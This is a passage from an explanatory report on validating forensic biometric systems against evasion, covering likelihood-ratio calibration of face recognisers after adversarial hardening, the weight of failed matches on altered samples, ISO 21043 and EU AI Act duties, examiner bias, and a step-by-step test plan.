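Here Λₛ and Λ_d are the likelihood ratios the system gave the Nₛ same-speaker pairs and the N_d different-speaker pairs. A same-speaker pair with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds only 0.014 to the first sum, while one with a likelihood ratio of 1/100 adds 6.7. A system that gives every pair a likelihood ratio of 1 has a Cllr of 1. Morrison and colleagues consider 1 the only logical limit because a system with a lower Cllr provides useful information on average, even if most of its likelihood ratios are modest.

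A Tippett plot graphs every likelihood ratio from the validation. If those ratios range from 1/1,000 to 100 and the case produces a ratio of 10,000, Morrison and colleagues regard that ratio as suspicious and probably a mistake.

Their list of recording conditions includes deliberate disguise, alongside whispering, emotion and illness. A practitioner who suspects a disguise should therefore validate the system on disguised speech. If no suitable validation exists and the practitioner cannot obtain the data for one, they recommend stopping. Applied strictly, this would rule out likelihood ratios in many evasion cases, because laboratories seldom have recordings altered by the same method as the caller's.

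The practitioner decides whether the test data resemble the case closely enough, and this is the step at which an unfamiliar disguise is most likely to be missed. Morrison and colleagues accept that the decision is a subjective judgement. They want the practitioner to tell the court this and to describe the data, which at least allows an opposing expert to object that the test speakers raised their pitch while the caller used software.

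A low Cllr from a vendor's brochure does not replace this work. *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* notes that different studies use different data, which makes their systems hard to compare. A Cllr measured on clean, undisguised speech gives very little information about how a system will perform on disguised speech over a telephone.

### New calibration after hardening

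The consensus concerns voices, but the same reasoning applies to a face recogniser. The likelihood ratio of a similarity score s is

LR(s) = f(s | same person) / f(s | different people)

where f describes how common the score is among pairs of each kind. Adversarial training changes the embeddings, so it can change both distributions. If both are normal curves with the same standard deviation σ, and μₛ and μ_d are the mean scores of same-person and different-person pairs, then

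ln LR(s) = (μₛ − μ_d) × (s − (μₛ + μ_d)/2) / σ²

The figures below are invented to illustrate a pattern that Kim and colleagues' results suggested, in which hardening moves strangers' embeddings closer together.

| | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, same person | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Mean score, different people | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Threshold for a false match rate of 0.1% | 0.36 | 0.71 |
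| Likelihood ratio of a score of 0.45 | 970 | 1/20 |

A score of 0.45 from the ordinary model is about 970 times more probable if the photographs show one person than if they show two, but the same score from the hardened model is 20 times more probable if they show two. A laboratory that installed the hardened model and kept the old conversion from scores to strength of evidence would report this score to the court as strong evidence against a suspect when it favours him.

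The laboratory could detect this mistake by computing the Cllr. On these assumptions, it is about 0.01 for the ordinary model and 3.6 for the hardened model with the old conversion, which is far worse than always reporting a likelihood ratio of 1. Fitting a new calibration model to the hardened model's scores lowers the Cllr to 0.24. The likelihood ratios are then correct but usually closer to 1 than before, because calibration cannot restore the lost separation between matching and non-matching pairs.

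These figures are for unaltered photographs. The hardened model may well distinguish people better in altered ones, so the laboratory must validate the models under each condition before choosing one for a case. Adding an input filter or changing the face detector can shift the scores too, so it requires the same validation. Morrison and colleagues also want scores to account for how typical a voice's features are in the relevant population. A plain cosine similarity does not do this, and the example does not address the problem.

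### When a suspected evader does not match

Suppose the ordinary model in the example gives two photographs a score of 0.20, well below its threshold. Under a calibration based on unaltered photographs, that score is about 970 times more probable if the two show different people than if they show the same person. Now suppose the alteration the suspected evader used lowers the mean same-person score from 0.60 to 0.25 and leaves strangers' scores unchanged. A score of 0.20 is then 2.7 times more probable if the photographs show the same person. The system still reports no match, but the score is weak evidence that the suspect is in the photograph.

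Often an investigator has only the decision and not the score. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* gives a formula for the likelihood ratio of a decision, which is the share of same-source comparisons that receive it divided by the share of different-source comparisons that do. For a failed match, this is

false non-match rate / (1 − false match rate)

The table applies the formula to an illustrative ordinary case and to results from earlier sections.

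| Samples | False non-match rate | False match rate | Odds a failed match gives for different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (illustrative) | 1% | 0.1% | 100 to 1 |
| Visibly edited faces, hardened model | 16% | 1% | 6 to 1 |
| Visibly edited faces, original model | 29% | 1% | 3.4 to 1 |
| Altered fingerprints | 83% | Near 0 | 1.2 to 1 |

The edited faces come from *StyleAT*'s LFW test at the second-highest budget, and the fingerprints are the before-and-after pairs that Yoon and colleagues compared. A failed match between those fingerprints hardly changes the odds.

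The laboratory may not know whether anyone altered the sample. If it puts the probability of alteration at h, assuming the sample is the suspect's, the false non-match rate to use is h × (rate on altered samples) + (1 − h) × (rate on unaltered samples). If h is only 10%, and the rates are 83% on altered samples and 1% on unaltered ones, the result is 9.2%. A failed match then favours the explanation that the samples came from different people by about 11 to 1, instead of the 100 to 1 it would have been if alteration were ruled out.

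When a print may have been altered, a match keeps much more of its value as evidence than a non-match does. If 17% of altered prints still match their owners and 0.1% of strangers' prints match, a match has a likelihood ratio of 170. This ratio holds only if alteration does not make false matches more common, so the laboratory must also measure the false match rate on altered prints.

As with damaged fingerprints, the laboratory should therefore report a failed match as inconclusive, not as an exclusion, and describe the suspected alteration.

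### What laboratories can be required to do

The AI Act comes closest to requiring tests against evasion, while the forensic standards only imply them. The analysis part of ISO 21043, published in June 2025, requires laboratories to validate methods, including software, before using them. The test items must come from known sources and be comparable to those in casework. When a laboratory changes a validated method, it must determine the effect and, if the change affects the original validation, validate the method again.

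Together, these clauses cover most of what the examples above call for. A laboratory whose casework includes altered fingerprints cannot show that clean ones are comparable to what it examines, and a hardened model is a changed method. But the clause on validation recommends testing "robustness" where applicable without mentioning evasion, so a laboratory could take this to mean blur and noise. The clause also allows laboratories to treat off-the-shelf software as sufficiently validated for its intended purpose, as long as they verify it on site, but this does not cover altered samples that the vendor never intended the product to handle.

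The part of ISO 21043 on interpretation is less strict. Methods must suit their intended use, and relevant validation studies should support them. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) explains how to follow the standard with systems that a laboratory has calibrated and validated under casework conditions. In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator has issued guidance broadly compatible with the interpretation part and plans further guidance for each discipline.

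Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against attacks that include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. This term covers computed perturbations and probably patterns that a person wears, but it is less certain that it covers a scarred fingertip. The article does not prescribe a test, although a provider could hardly show that its measures work without one.

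These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include those used in biometrics and law enforcement, is 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* links the cybersecurity requirements to the new timetable.

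According to Legal 500, a system already in use on that date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities, however, had until 2 August 2030 to comply under the Act's original text, whether or not the design changes. Retraining a recogniser against attacks might count as a significant change. If it does, a vendor could postpone its duties for a few years by leaving an old model unhardened, which is contrary to the purpose of Article 15.

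The remaining European texts are advisory. *Independent Evaluation of Biometric Technology in the EU* (March 2026) is a policy brief that eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border and police databases, wrote with Europol and others. It says that evaluations should measure robustness to attacks, among other things, and that hardly anyone except NIST tests systematically for presentation and morphing attacks. It recommends a shared European data collection and a test platform, which would test only algorithms at first and complete systems later. Neapolis University Pafos' *Biometric Vulnerabilities and Law Enforcement* (2026) reports that Europol wants dedicated units for testing and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

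An agency can still require evasion testing in a purchase contract now. For attacks in front of the sensor, it can specify the measures in ISO/IEC 30107-3.

### Examiners as a second check

Laboratories usually have a trained examiner review what the software finds. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) reanalysed several tests of face examiners. In one, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale. The table groups their answers for five of the pairs.

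| Pair | Leaned towards different people | Neither | Leaned towards same person | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, clearest | 1 | 1 | 55 | 27 |
| Same person, second hardest | 17 | 8 | 32 | 1.1 |
| Same person, hardest | 14 | 22 | 21 | 0.89 |
| Different people, hardest | 39 | 4 | 14 | 0.41 |
| Different people, clearest | 54 | 0 | 3 | 0.07 |

Over all 20 pairs, the examiners leaned the wrong way in about 13% of their answers on same-person pairs and 14% on different-person pairs.

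Aggadi and colleagues calculated the likelihood ratios by fitting a normal curve to the spread of examiners' answers on each pair, then comparing the combined curve for same-person pairs with the one for different-person pairs. Even the clearest same-person pair had a likelihood ratio of only 27, although 30 of the 57 examiners had declared strong support. Some laboratories' scales define strong support as a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Aggadi and colleagues conclude that examiners' wording overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude.

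The gap may be smaller in everyday work, because the organisers chose the pairs partly for their difficulty and because 20 pairs with overlapping answers can hardly produce a likelihood ratio in the thousands. But photographs of suspected evaders are likely to be difficult too, so the warning applies to them more than to most photographs.

Aggadi and colleagues do not describe any test of deliberate disguise, so the error rates do not show how well examiners can identify a disguised person. The earlier cases suggest that people often notice something odd but have more trouble identifying the person, as the untrained listeners in the 2017 voice study did.

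The order in which the software lists candidates can also influence the examiner. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues tested this in 2012 with 23 fingerprint examiners, by changing the position of the matching print in candidate lists that the examiners received as part of their normal work. The position of the matching print affected whether examiners missed it. They also falsely identified prints near the top of the list more often, even when the matching print was further down. An evader's own record is likely to rank low, so this tendency helps him and puts the strangers ranked above him at greater risk of false identification.

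A laboratory can reduce the software's influence on an examiner by hiding the scores, shuffling the candidates and having the examiner record a conclusion before seeing the software's result. It should still not treat the two results as independent evidence. Suppose the software gives a likelihood ratio of 100 and the examiner's conclusion is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying them to get 2,000 is correct only if the two results are statistically independent. Both depend on the same pair of photographs, and a good disguise may cause errors in both.

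Experts disagree about how to validate an examiner. *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023) defends competency tests of the individual expert as one way to validate voice comparison by ear and acoustic measurement. It rejects the view, which it attributes to Morrison, that only one kind of validation is acceptable. Whichever side is right, a competency test without disguised samples does not show how the expert handles them.

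### A test plan

The following plan combines the requirements above with the lessons of the earlier cases.

1. **Define the use.** The laboratory writes down whether it wants leads or evidence for court, which kinds of alteration it expects, and which results would make it reject the model. It does this before it sees any results.
2. **Collect samples that resemble casework.** It needs altered and unaltered samples of the same people, taken with the kind of camera, scanner or telephone line that its cases involve. None of these people may appear in the training data. eu-LISA advises real operational data for measuring accuracy, but notes that the legal basis for using it in tests is often unclear, so the laboratory should settle this first.
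3. **Include enough people.** If nobody in a group of 300 evades the system, the true evasion rate could still be 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Ten photographs each of 30 people are much weaker evidence, since they are not independent.
4. **Hold back some attacks.** At least one kind of alteration stays out of both the hardening and the calibration. The laboratory reports the results for each kind separately.
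5. **Bring in an independent team that knows the defence.** The team designs adaptive attacks on the complete system, including the face detector and any tampering detector. eu-LISA warns that vendors and the private laboratories they pay disclose little about their methods, so the agency should choose the team and own the report.
6. **Measure what the use requires.** For leads, this is the share of searches that miss the right record in a gallery of realistic size, together with the number of strangers returned. For court, it is the Cllr and the Tippett plot for each condition. Examiners judge a sample of the same pairs without seeing the scores.
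7. **Repeat the test after every update.** The laboratory runs a fixed set of pairs through the old and new versions. If the scores have shifted, it fits a new calibration model and validates again. The independent team then tries new attacks, because the old ones may fail on the new version only by accident.

The laboratory should also keep each version of the model it has used in a case. If the defence challenges a likelihood ratio two years later, an expert can then repeat the comparison with the original model and calibration, and again with the current ones. If the two likelihood ratios differ, the laboratory would have to explain why to the court.
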